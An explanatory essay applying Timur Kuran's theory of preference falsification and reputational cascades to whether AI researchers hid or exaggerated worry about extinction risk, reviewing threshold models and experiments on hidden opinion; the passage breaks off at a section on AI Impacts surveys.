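# Preference falsification and reputational cascades among AI researchers about extinction risk

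## What preference falsification and reputational cascades are

Preference falsification is expressing a view in public that differs from one's private view because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and later used it to explain how an opinion that almost everyone seems to hold can lose its public support within weeks. This happens through a reputational cascade, in which people voice a view, sincerely or not, because each new speaker changes how much the next person expects to lose in standing, career prospects, money or friendships by stating a view.

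Both ideas bear on a dispute among people who build and study artificial intelligence about whether it could cause human extinction. Some think it could, some think the idea is groundless, and many have said nothing in public. One explanation for the silence is that worried researchers kept quiet to protect their careers, until signed statements and resignations made it safer to speak. A more skeptical account is that the statements created pressure of their own, so that people who were never very worried began to sound worried.

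The account of hidden worry depends on three claims that people often treat as one: that researchers' private and public views differed, that social penalties caused the difference, and that visible dissent reduced those penalties. Each of the last two can be false even if the one before it is true. An engineer may keep her view private because her contract forbids her to discuss her work, not because she fears her colleagues' reaction. Researchers who do fear that reaction may stay silent even after reading an open letter from others who dissent.

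### Private views and public views

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tried to explain why revolutions come as a surprise but seem inevitable afterwards. The Iranian monarchy fell in January 1979. In September 1977 the CIA had judged the Shah's position very secure, and as late as spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the revolution from exile, was telling close associates that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. Kuran argued that Iranians who disliked the regime had hidden their dislike while the opposition looked weak, so the government, foreign observers and other Iranians who shared it did not know how widespread it was. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, explained the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe the same way, and his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) added studies of caste in India and racial policy in the United States.

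In the 1989 article, a private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot. By the same standard, an AI researcher's private view is what she would say under credible anonymity, and her public view is what she says under her own name. What she tells a friend over dinner is not necessarily her private view. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, imagine a graduate student who plays down the danger of a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and then exaggerates it to reporters, when she believes neither account. A machine-learning student who scoffs at extinction risk in the lab but frets about it among people who worry about extinction might be doing the same.

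The word "preference" is also a poor fit for much of this topic, because a researcher's estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone is a belief about a future fact. In their article on public scares over pollution and other hazards, Kuran and Sunstein separate a person's risk judgment (how large she thinks a danger is) from her risk preference (which dangers she would rather live with) and her policy preference (what she wants done about them). They use the term "knowledge falsification" for publicly misstating a risk judgment. A researcher who privately puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent but tells a conference panel that the idea is science fiction commits knowledge falsification. If she admits to the 10 per cent but hides that she would like governments to halt the largest training runs, she falsifies a preference. The two usually occur together, because anyone who feigns a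 preference also has to feign reasons for it. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, includes both in the basic idea that people do not always say what they prefer or what they believe.

Preference falsification comes in degrees. In the most extreme form, a person asserts the opposite of what she thinks. Kuran and Sunstein also count milder conduct, such as suppressing a doubt or presenting intense fear as mild concern. Plain silence is harder to classify. In his book, Kuran treats it separately as self-censorship, on the ground that withholding a view is passive while falsification is a performance. The distinction matters in the case of AI researchers because the behavior to be explained is mostly silence, and people are silent about most things for no interesting reason.

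These terms do not imply blame. Kuran and Sunstein point out that an ignorant person who goes along with well-trained professionals in a meeting, for fear of looking foolish, may be helping the group.

### When a worried person speaks

Kuran's book divides what a person gets from taking a public position into three parts. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome the position helps bring about. Reputational utility comes from how other people treat her for taking it. Expressive utility comes from saying what she thinks, and falls as her words move further from her view.

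The 1989 article uses two of these. Kuran drops intrinsic utility because one voice among very many barely affects the outcome, so a person takes the outcome as given and considers only her own gains and losses. He calls the expressive part integrity. The person then compares two totals, and the same comparison applies to AI researchers once the labels are changed.

Suppose that a researcher can take one of two public positions: 0, that extinction from AI is no serious worry, or 1, that it is. Her private view, x, lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Let S be the share of her colleagues whom she expects to take position 1 in public. Each camp rewards its members, and a larger camp has more to give, so the reputational return on position 1 is F(S), which rises with S, and the return on position 0 is f(1 − S), which falls as S rises. Integrity is worth N(x) to her if she takes position 1 and N(1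 − x) if she takes position 0, where N is larger the closer her words are to her view. She speaks up for position 1 when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

which rearranges to

N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S).

The left side is the integrity she gains by voicing the worry instead of denying it, and the right side is the reputation she loses by voicing it. The right side shrinks as S rises. Her threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal, which is the share of others who must already be speaking before she will.

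As an invented example, let f(1 − S) = 1 + 4(1 − S), F(S) = 1 + 4S and N(x) = 4x. The condition then reduces to S > 1 − x. A researcher with a private view of 0.9 speaks once she expects more than 10% of her colleagues to do so, and one with a private view of 0.6 stays silent until she expects more than 40% to.

Kuran gives everyone in the 1989 model the same three functions, so their thresholds differ only because their private views do. His book relaxes this assumption. People differ in how much they need approval and in how much it bothers them to misrepresent their views. Their circumstances differ too. A tenured professor and a junior employee whose visa depends on her job might be equally worried and have very different thresholds, so a high threshold doesn't show that someone is unworried.

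Leaving out intrinsic utility is more questionable here than it was for Iran. The field is small, and a few of its members are famous enough to move opinion by themselves. Someone who thinks everybody may die also places an enormous value on the outcome, so even a tiny chance of affecting it may have a significant expected value. This could lead a worried person to speak out whatever the personal consequences, or just as easily to keep quiet and stay in a job where she has some influence.

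### Ten researchers

The idea of a threshold is older than Kuran's theory. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used the example of a riot. Joining becomes safer as the riot grows, because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before they will, and it varies because people want different amounts of safety. Each person in the model weighs the risks and benefits of joining rather than being carried away by the mob, and the crowd's behaviour depends on how the thresholds are distributed.

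Ten researchers might all be privately alarmed about extinction but differ in how many others must speak before they will. If those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first researcher speaks and nobody follows, because each of the other nine is waiting for at least two people. A journalist would then report one worried researcher and nine colleagues at ease.

If one of the researchers with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1 instead, all ten would speak. The first speaker would prompt the researcher who needs 1, those two would prompt the researcher who needs 2, and so on. The journalist would then report unanimous alarm, although the average threshold fell only from 4.6 to 4.5 and nothing else about the group changed.

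If the 2 is put back, and the researcher who needs nobody signs a joint letter with the two who need 2, each of those two has the two others she requires, though nobody has become braver. With three names out, the researcher who needs 3 joins, then the one who needs 4, and so on until all ten again speak. The same ten people, with the same thresholds, can therefore settle at one speaker or at ten, depending on whether three of them find a way to move at once. An open letter can give them a way to do this, particularly if its organisers promise to publish no names until they have enough of them.

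Kuran proposed a measure of how much sudden change is possible in a calm situation. It takes the size of the possible shift, subtracts the jump in expected support needed to trigger it, and divides by the largest conceivable shift. For the ten researchers, when the group is stable with only one speaking out, the possible shift is nine tenths and the jump needed is about one tenth, which gives 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. From outside, the group would look no different from a calm group that scores 0.

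In Kuran's model, three changes can move such a group. A jump in expected support can start a cascade if the thresholds already permit one. A change in rewards and penalties can make a cascade possible and can also start it. A rise in private discontent can make a cascade possible but cannot start one by itself. In one case Kuran constructs, a fifth of the population privately holds the most radical view available, but nobody says so because each expects to be alone. Similarly, a frightening new AI system could raise private worry throughout the field without producing any public statements.

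Counting everyone equally is a simplification. Kuran gives each person a weight, because a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more to a regime than a peasant in a remote district. Kuran and Sunstein add that conviction also matters, since five people who insist intensely on something may exert more pressure than fifty who are mildly concerned. A Nobel laureate and a doctoral student each add one name to a letter, but their signatures do not put the same pressure on the next person.

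### Cascades of reputation and cascades of belief

The sequence of one speaker, then two, then ten could also arise in a group where nobody hid their views. Suppose the researchers start with no firm opinion. One says he is alarmed. A second, who respects him, becomes alarmed because he is. A third sees two competent colleagues agree, and the rest follow as the apparent weight of expert opinion grows. This is an informational cascade, in which people adopt a view because they treat others' statements as evidence that it is true.

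Kuran and Sunstein distinguish informational from reputational cascades by motive. In an informational cascade, people want to know the truth and free-ride on what others seem to know. In a reputational cascade, they want to win approval or avoid disapproval, so they speak as if they shared the dominant view, whatever they privately think. The two look alike in public, but secret ballots held before and after the cascade would tell them apart. Among the ten, a purely informational cascade would raise the number of worried people in the secret ballot from one or two to ten, while a purely reputational one would leave the result unchanged.

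Purely reputational cascades are rare, according to Kuran and Sunstein, because most people care about both the truth and their standing. A public statement may change a listener's mind, and it also shows her which views are in favor. These two effects can work against each other. In one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, a woman has become convinced that a contaminated site is dangerous but pretends to be untroubled because she fears a prominent newspaper columnist who disagrees and could damage her career. Her pretense slows the spread of a concern that other people are expressing sincerely, and most of society may end up dismissing a grave risk.

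That example resembles what people allege about AI, but most of the article concerns errors in the other direction. Its main cases are Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, and Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm in both cases was greater than the evidence justified. They describe officials who endorse reports of danger despite knowing of data that cast doubt on them, and a scientist who thinks treated apples are safe but publicly calls for a ban. They call people who try to start such cascades availability entrepreneurs, after the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. The theory applies to exaggerated worry as well as hidden worry. Whether researchers understate or overstate the risk from AI is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which statement their colleagues,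 employers and friends reward.

### What the last speakers think

The left side of Kuran's inequality is the gain in integrity from voicing the worry, and it is positive only for someone whose private view is above one half. So as long as speaking hurts a person's reputation on balance, anyone who speaks is privately on the worried side, because only a gain in integrity could make up for the loss.

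Once the worried camp has grown large enough, the right side turns negative. Voicing alarm then improves a researcher's reputation, so it no longer shows that she is privately worried. With the invented numbers from above, a researcher whose private view is 0.2, or almost unconcerned, voices alarm as soon as she expects more than eight tenths of her colleagues to do the same. If she expects nine tenths, she loses 2.4 units of integrity and gains 3.2 units of reputation. We can't tell from his signature whether the last of the ten researchers is such a person or is deeply worried but the sole earner in his family.

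A cascade can therefore reveal opinion in its early stages and hide it in its later ones. Kuran found both in Iran. The crowds who shouted for the Shah's death included many people who had done well under him and stood to lose a great deal under clerical rule. Kuran thought this helped explain why the new regime repressed its own supporters, since its leaders had reason to suspect that a counter-movement could grow just as theirs had. People also misreport their past views. After a revolution it is prudent to claim an early conversion, and Kuran notes something milder after elections, when more people say they voted for the winner than did. If a researcher says in a year of general alarm that she had privately been alarmed for a decade, she may well be telling the truth, but her statement is weak evidence of it.

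Early speakers are better evidence, but some of them may sacrifice little by speaking. Kuran and Sunstein observe that some people find general disapproval rewarding because it brings them approval, or even a position of leadership, within a dissident group. They also allow for local cascades, which spread through a subcommunity but not the wider population. Someone who looks like a lone dissenter among machine-learning researchers may therefore be saying exactly what her friends and funders expect to hear. We can't tell whether she sacrificed anything by speaking unless we know whose opinion of her she cares about.

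### Why common knowledge matters

In Kuran's model, S is a person's expectation about what other people will say. Other people's private opinions affect S only as far as they help the person predict how those people will behave, and knowing that one's colleagues are worried helps less with this than one would suppose.

Suppose a pollster surveys the ten researchers anonymously, finds that eight are worried, and sends each researcher the result in a separate letter. Each now knows that most of the group is worried. Consider one of the two researchers who will speak only if two others do. She has seen one colleague speak, so she needs one more. The other researcher with the same threshold would come forward with her only if he expected her to, and she doesn't know whether he received a letter. If he didn't, he still thinks he is nearly alone and will stay silent. If he did, he is equally unsure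 about her. So all eight worried researchers can know that most of the group is worried without anyone else speaking up.

If the pollster reads the result aloud with all ten in the room, the figure becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each of the two can then work out that the other has the same reasons she does, and that the other can see this too. The announcement doesn't force anyone to speak, since the group can still be stable with one speaker, but it does let the two reasonably plan on speaking together. A signed letter goes further because it makes the speaking itself common knowledge, so no one has to guess whether colleagues will act on their worry.

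Kuran does not use the term in the 1989 article, but his model relies on a similar idea. He assumes that everyone has the same expectation of the opposition's strength. He says a revolution could start when an exposure of widespread preference falsification convinces people that the opposition has more hidden support than the tipping point requires. Such exposures are uncommon because, although any citizen could in principle poll the others, polling takes time and money and most of the benefit would go to other people. Political leaders can expose hidden support instead. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations that every Iranian could see and could see others seeing. He could do this without knowing how opinion was distributed, as long as he sensed that a great deal of it was hidden.

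Real people may not closely resemble the ten researchers. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, drew on evidence from the same Iranian revolution and found that confusion dominated people's experience of it. They acted largely on their best guesses about what others would do, and those guesses could change fast, in ways that neither participants nor observers could foresee. If he is right, a person's threshold is less like a fixed number and more like a summary of what she currently believes about others. The arithmetic still shows how small differences can have large effects, but it doesn't justify saying that a particular researcher's threshold was four.

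### Other reasons for silence and then speech

If few people in a field mention extinction at first and many do later, hidden worry is one of several possible explanations.

Researchers who stayed silent may have been sincerely unconcerned. They may have changed their minds on new evidence, such as a system that does what they had thought impossible. They may have been legally bound by confidentiality terms or a promise not to disparage an employer. They may have had little interest in the question and would have given a mild answer if asked. Or they may have stayed silent for tactical reasons. A researcher might avoid talking about extinction because she thinks it makes officials stop listening to her about nearer dangers, then start talking about it when she judges that they are ready. Her private and public views do differ while she is silent, but this falls outside the definition of preference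 falsification because she is trying to improve the outcome, not protect her own standing.

These histories leave different traces.

| Explanation | Anonymous and signed answers from the same people | When the belief changed | What sets off speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification under social pressure | Differ, most where colleagues or employers can punish | Well before speech | Other people's speech, or protection from the penalty |
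| Sincere unconcern | Agree, and show little worry | Not at all, unless something else intervenes | Nothing; the speakers are other people |
| New evidence | Agree at every date | Shortly before speech | The evidence, even among people who have no contact |
| Legal restraint | May differ, on matters the contract covers | Before speech | The end of the restraint |
| Low interest | Agree, but shift with the wording | Hardly at all | A question from a journalist or a pollster |
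| Tactical messaging | Differ, according to whom the speaker hopes to persuade | Before speech | A moment when speech looks useful |

The most direct test of preference falsification is to put the same question to the same kind of people privately and publicly. Ideally, a pollster would randomly assign researchers to an anonymous form or a signed one. If she instead compares an anonymous survey with voluntary public statements, the gap may arise because the people who choose to speak publicly differ from those surveyed. Respondents also have to believe that the survey is anonymous, which is hard in a company where a job title and a start date identify a person. List experiments are one remedy. Each respondent reports only how many statements on a list she agrees with, so no one can tell which ones. A second group sees the same list without the sensitive statement, and the difference between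 the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with it.

A pollster can also ask people what they think their colleagues believe and compare the guesses with the colleagues' own anonymous answers. Large errors in one direction would indicate what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. Such errors would be expected if people hide their views, but they do not prove that anyone did, because people who never discuss a subject will also misjudge one another.

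The best way to tell whether researchers are responding to new evidence or had been hiding their worry is to establish when they became worried. This requires a record from before the change, such as a diary, an old email or an anonymous survey. Recollection is not enough because, as Kuran noted, people may backdate their conversions. Belief and speech may also shift together. Sunstein argues in *#MeToo as a Revolutionary Cascade* that such movements change preferences and beliefs as well as revealing them. Kuran's 1989 model cannot represent this because it takes private preferences as given. A researcher who becomes more worried after reading a colleague's statement, and also feels freer to say so, belongs in two rows of the table.

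The order in which people speak out can also help show whether they had been hiding their views or have changed them. If fear of social penalties kept people silent, the first to speak should be the most convinced and those with least to lose, such as the retired, the tenured and the rich. If evidence changed people's minds, the first should be those closest to the evidence, whatever their position. Resignations are harder to interpret because a person who leaves a company may escape her managers' displeasure, her colleagues' disapproval and some of the company's legal restrictions all at once. What she says afterwards does not show which of them had kept her quiet.

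None of these tests checks the third claim, that visible dissent made speaking out less risky for others. To support that claim, a study would have to compare people whose close colleagues had spoken out with similar people whose colleagues had not, and find that the first group spoke out sooner without having become more worried.

### Can the theory be wrong?

Hidden opinion can seem to explain any outcome. If researchers speak up in large numbers, someone can say they had been hiding their worry, and if they stay silent, that they are still hiding it. If a cascade fails, someone can say the thresholds for speaking up were a little too high, and nobody can refute this because nobody observed the thresholds beforehand.

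Kuran anticipated much of this. The 1989 article ends by explaining why historians make revolutions look inevitable. Once a regime has fallen, the signs that pointed to its fall come to mind most easily, and a large event seems to need a large cause. He thought his own theory implied that the timing of revolutions would continue to surprise people, because people conceal the information needed to forecast them. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, turned this into a refutable claim, which would be wrong if a theory accurately predicted future revolutions, including their dates. In the same symposium, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that prediction is possible with the right theory and good data, and gave his own forecast of the Soviet Union's demise as an example.

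The reply is fair about the timing of cascades, but it does not help establish whether a particular group was hiding anything. Surprise is also weak support for the theory, because observers would be just as surprised if people changed their minds quickly and sincerely. Sunstein makes a related complaint about hindsight, which is that history runs only once and small accidents might have started or stopped any given cascade. Computer models can be run many times, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports simulations of interacting agents designed to test Kuran's explanation of why political cascades are possible but rare. The simulations required a more precise and elaborate version of the theory than the original. Simulations of this kind can show that the mechanism is coherent, but not that it operated among any actual group of people.

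Measuring private views before anyone knows how things will turn out would keep the theory from being circular. If researchers gave alarmed answers anonymously in a year when they were publicly calm, their hidden worry was observed at the time, not inferred afterwards. If their anonymous answers were calm too, the theory is wrong about them, even if many signed a letter later. Kuran hoped for such measurements in 1989 and pointed to work at the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, on detecting shifts in private preferences and identifying why they diverge from public ones. He also noted that announcing that a regime is close to collapse might bring the collapse on, or might prompt the government to prevent it. A survey that found many AI researchers privately worried could likewise change what they were willing to say, once their colleagues had read it.

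## What experiments on other groups show about hidden opinion

Psychologists, economists and sociologists have measured hidden opinion in groups outside AI research, including Californian undergraduates, young Saudi husbands and American psychology professors. Their studies cover most parts of Kuran's theory: whether people change their answers when others can see them, whether they misjudge their peers' opinions, what they do when that mistake is corrected, and why they sometimes punish others for opinions they hold themselves.

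### Answers that other people can see

The simplest experiment puts the same questions to two randomly chosen groups and tells only one of them that other people will see the answers. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, did this with undergraduates at two campuses of the University of California. Students in the private group read that nobody, including the research team, would link their answers to them. Students in the public group read that about 200 other students would see their individual answers, and that they needn't type in their names because the laboratory already had them. In the last of three waves the screen also displayed the student's name. (In the first wave, at least, the warning was a bluff of sorts, since Braghieri anonymised the answers before anyone else saw them.)

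Everyone then rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with ten statements, including one about whether the government should pay reparations for slavery. An earlier survey had found that, for each statement, one answer was more acceptable on campus than the other. As a check, everyone also rated five harmless statements, including one about whether to abolish the penny.

In the first wave of about 320 students, Braghieri found that public answers to the sensitive statements were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end than private ones. That is roughly half a point on the scale, or a quarter of the gap between liberal students' private answers and everyone else's. When Braghieri pooled all three waves, 1,699 students, the effect fell to about 0.13 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.07, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Answers to the harmless statements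 did not shift detectably. Social pressure probably moved the answers to the sensitive statements, but not far on average.

Most of the average shift came from students whose private views were unpopular. Moderates and conservatives shifted much more than liberals, who had little to hide on a liberal campus. In the first wave, the gap between the two camps was about one and a half times as wide in private as in public, so anyone relying on the public answers would have underestimated the disagreement on campus by about a third.

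If every student added one point to her true answer in public, an observer could subtract it. But students differ in how much they care about their image, so a public 7 may come from someone who privately thinks 7 or 4. Braghieri calls this scrambling. To measure it, he checked how well students' answers predicted other facts about them, such as their politics or how much of a $100 prize they had anonymously pledged to a women's organisation. By this measure, the public answers in the first wave carried 25 to 50% less information than the private ones.

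Other students also had trouble correcting for the distortion. Orlando writes in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary of the study from Braghieri's university, that students who had not been reminded about social pressure tended to take their peers' public statements as sincere. But when Braghieri showed students at the second campus the public answers and asked them to forecast the private ones, they overestimated how much social pressure had distorted the public answers. People who look for hidden worry among AI researchers are more like the students who made forecasts, and they may well overestimate the effect of social pressure too.

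### The list experiment

Braghieri's private group had only his word that their answers were anonymous. A list experiment doesn't depend on such a promise.

Suppose a pollster randomly splits 200 AI researchers into two groups of 100. The first group sees three statements: that conferences should pay their reviewers, that doctoral programmes are too long, and that governments should fund public computing clusters. Each researcher reports only how many of the statements she agrees with, and the average is 1.5. The second group sees the same three statements plus a fourth, that AI has at least a one in ten chance of causing human extinction, and their average is 1.9. Because the split was random, the pollster can attribute the extra 0.4 to the fourth statement and estimate that 40% of researchers agree with it. If only 25% of a comparable group agree when they have to sign their answers, the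 signed answers understate agreement by about 15 percentage points.

Keeping individual answers secret makes the estimate less precise, because opinions on reviewers and doctoral programmes add noise to the count. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% margin of error on that 40% is about 25 points either way. The pollster would need around 2,500 researchers in each half to reduce it to 5 points. She also has to choose the other statements so that few people agree with all of them, since a researcher who reports agreeing with four out of four reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one.

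A list experiment can also show that people are not hiding their views from the pollster. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) asked about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. When asked directly in an anonymous online survey, 82% agreed. The list version gave 80%. The men were apparently candid in the anonymous survey, so the direct question would have been enough.

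### Misjudging one's peers

Bursztyn and colleagues paid the same Saudi men for accurate guesses about how the other respondents had answered, and 92% guessed too low. A separate experiment in Riyadh found the same error among neighbours. In it, 500 men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. Privately, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room did.

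*Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993), the classic study of this kind of error, found that Princeton students believed they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was, which cannot be true of the average student. Among a group of students followed for a semester, the men's own attitudes drifted towards the norm they mistakenly perceived, while the women's did not. This makes hidden opinion harder to find, because a misjudged norm can eventually change people's private views. If a young researcher joins a lab where nobody seems worried about extinction, pretends not to be worried and after two years no longer is, an anonymous survey in her third year will find no hidden worry.

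People can misjudge each other's opinions even when no one has lied. In a further survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, many Saudi men said they rarely or very rarely discussed women working with male friends and relatives. These men made large errors about other men's opinions, while those who often discussed the subject made very small ones. The subject may have come up rarely because men feared disapproval or because it didn't interest them.

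In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 81 papers that had asked people about the opinions, behaviour or characteristics of others, and extracted 434 measured perceptions. More than half the respondents came within half a standard deviation of the truth on only a fifth of these. In about 80% of cases, the people who erred in the more common direction outnumbered those who erred in the other by at least three to two.

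Surveys find large, one-sided errors in second-order beliefs (people's beliefs about what other people believe) on most subjects, including many where nobody has a motive to hide anything. Such errors are therefore weaker evidence of hidden worry than they seem. As Bursztyn and Yang note, stereotypes or a habit of assuming that others think as we do could also produce them, and most existing studies can't distinguish these causes from social pressure.

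Studies have also found that people judge members of their own group more accurately than they judge outsiders, though most of this evidence comes from American Democrats and Republicans. This gives some reason to expect that people within a single lab misjudge each other less than, say, academic researchers and company staff do.

The review also warns that nearly all of these studies check guesses about a group against what its members say about themselves. On a heavily stigmatised subject, members may shade their own answers, so the guesses could be more accurate than the self-reports. If 30% of a lab's staff admit to serious worry and their colleagues guess 50%, the colleagues may have overestimated, or they may have heard worries in private that staff would not report in a survey.

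### What happens after a correction

In Riyadh, Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the men how many others in their session had agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then chose between an online gift card and registering his wife with a job-matching service. Among men who weren't told, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were told, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated how many agreed. This is what one would expect if the information itself, rather than the mention of the subject, caused the increase.

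Three to five months later the researchers telephoned the men again. In the uncorrected group, 6% of wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% had been to an interview, compared with 16% and 6% in the corrected group. The study was too small to establish whether more wives had found work.

The correction also changed women's choices. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group of them that 82% of young married men approved of women working outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18% chose the malls, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those who were.

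These results are relevant to the second and third claims about AI researchers, that social penalties cause silence and that visible agreement reduces those penalties, but they don't settle either claim even for Saudi Arabia. A man who learns that his neighbours approve of working women may stop fearing their disapproval, or he may change his own mind because he decides that so many people are probably right. Bursztyn and colleagues favour the first explanation because most of the men already approved, but they acknowledge that they didn't ask the men's opinions again afterwards. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working, the correction seemed to raise sign-ups about as much as among the rest, though with so few men the estimate is very uncertain.

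The misperception seems to hold up in other samples. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate, but it found markedly different patterns on three related questions about how women's employment affects the family. People can therefore misjudge their peers on one question but not on a related one. AI researchers' perceptions of their peers might likewise differ between whether AI could cause human extinction and whether to slow AI development.

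An experiment on donations tests more directly whether visible support makes dissent less risky. In his doctoral dissertation, Fiorin describes offering people a bonus if they let researchers donate to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. People who expected the surveyor to see their decision accepted less often than people who expected it to stay anonymous. The difference disappeared when participants came to think Donald Trump was more popular, either because they were told so during the experiment or because he had just won the 2016 election. In a second experiment, participants judged someone less harshly for publicly expressing a political view they disliked if most people around that person held it, but not for holding the view privately. So a visible majority seems to protect speakers even from listeners who disagree with them.

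Such effects may not last. Bursztyn and Yang found that corrections usually change what people believe about others, but that large changes in behaviour appear mostly in studies that measure behaviour immediately after the correction. The Saudi follow-up is one exception. Another is *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998), in which some first-year students discussed how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, while others discussed how to make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

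### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

Some people who hide their views not only go along with others but also criticise those who voice the views they secretly share. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) built a computer model of how this could spread. A few true believers follow a norm and press others to follow it, while everyone else privately rejects it. A person who rejects the norm complies once the pressure from the people she can see outweighs her conviction. If the pressure outweighs her conviction and the effort of enforcement combined, she presses others too, and they can't tell her from a true believer.

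In the model, the result depended on who could see whom. When everyone could see everyone else, a handful of believers never established the norm. When people could see only their neighbours, the norm could catch on in one spot and spread from there. For example, if a population of 1,000 has one believer, she is a negligible part of what people see when everyone is visible, but she is a quarter of what a neighbour who sees only four people observes. If that neighbour gives in and starts enforcing the norm, each of the neighbour's other neighbours now sees an enforcer too. Adding a few links to distant parts of the population made the norm less likely to spread, because they let people see how many others were ignoring it.

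In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) proposed that people enforce norms they dislike in order to prove that their own compliance is sincere. In two laboratory experiments, one using a wine tasting and the other the evaluation of an academic text, participants who had gone along with a dubious group verdict under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had dissented from it. A third study found that observers took enforcement as a sign of real conviction.

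If this happens among AI researchers, their ridicule is poor evidence of what they believe. A researcher who mocks a colleague's fear of extinction may share it. In groups where worry is the respectable view, a researcher who scolds colleagues for complacency may be less worried than she sounds.

How much a public statement reveals about the speaker can depend on how many others are making it. In *Virtue Signals*, Angeli and Lowe compared academics' tweets about racial justice with their conduct. Academics who tweeted about it were more likely to favour minority students in an audit experiment (a covert test of how people treat applicants from different groups), and they worked with more Black co-authors. After the murder of George Floyd, when many more people were tweeting on the subject, the tweets became almost completely uninformative about conduct. Angeli and Lowe attribute this to the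 higher rewards for tweeting. Kuran's inequality implies the same pattern for late speakers.

### Psychology professors

The closest comparison to AI researchers is a study of scientists' views on scientific questions. Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, interviewed 41 professors in 2021 and then surveyed 470 about ten conclusions that many in the field regard as taboo. Several of these concerned differences between the sexes or between races. For each of the ten, some professors were 100% certain that it was true and others were 100% certain that it was false.

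The professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true also reported more self-censorship. So anyone who judged the field by what its members say aloud would think it more united against those conclusions than it is. People allege the same pattern in AI, in which one answer about extinction risk is respectable and some experts keep the other to themselves.

Two of the findings don't fit the simplest version of the theory. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and as much fear of the consequences, including dismissal. Job security may protect people less than one would think, or they may fear losing friends and collaborators. Either way, senior AI researchers who stay silent may still be withholding opinions. Most of the professors also opposed punishing colleagues for controversial conclusions and looked down on those who petition for retractions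 on moral grounds. They therefore feared penalties that most of their colleagues claimed not to want. This could be pluralistic ignorance, but the fear could also be justified, since a small and determined minority can seriously damage a career.

Unlike the experiments, the study by Clark and colleagues relied on professors' own reports of how much they censor themselves. People may exaggerate their own silence, particularly if they like to think of themselves as holding brave opinions.

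### From these groups to AI researchers

These experiments didn't recruit AI researchers, and it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to that group. Braghieri selected his statements because students had already told him that one answer was more acceptable than the other, but people disagree about whether any answer on extinction risk is more acceptable. His students risked their standing with some 200 others at their university, while an engineer at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) might risk a promotion or most of her friendships. That should make her more inclined to hide her view. But she may have no settled figure for the chance of extinction, so her public and private answers could differ just because she makes up a new one each time.

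Only the method of these experiments carries over to AI researchers. Anyone testing them would first have to find out which answer colleagues respect at each workplace. If employees of one company publicly understate their worry by 0.3 standard deviations and employees of another overstate it by the same amount, the two average to zero, and pooled survey results would wrongly suggest that nobody was hiding anything.

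The main step would be to randomly assign people to anonymous or signed forms, including some harmless professional questions to detect those who are simply more guarded under their own names. The sample would have to be large, since even with 1,699 students Braghieri could barely distinguish the average shift from zero. The signed form also raises an ethical problem, because people who complete it take a risk for the experiment. Braghieri warned students that others would see their answers and then removed the names, but this might not satisfy someone whose managers could recognise her from her answers alone.

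A second stage could test whether visible dissent makes speaking easier. The experimenter would tell a random half of the researchers how many of their colleagues are privately worried, then invite everyone to sign a public statement. Afterwards she would again ask each person anonymously for their own estimate of the risk, a step the Saudi study lacked. If the informed researchers signed more often but their estimates did not change, the information had made it easier to speak. If their estimates also rose, at least some of them had changed their minds.

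## What AI researchers answer in anonymous surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each time it has asked how likely AI is to lead to something as bad as human extinction, and it has published the answers without names. These surveys are the longest record of what AI researchers say about the subject in private. They began seven years before the widely signed open letters of 2023, so they provide evidence of researchers' earlier views that doesn't rely on later recollection.

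### Who answered, and what the questions were

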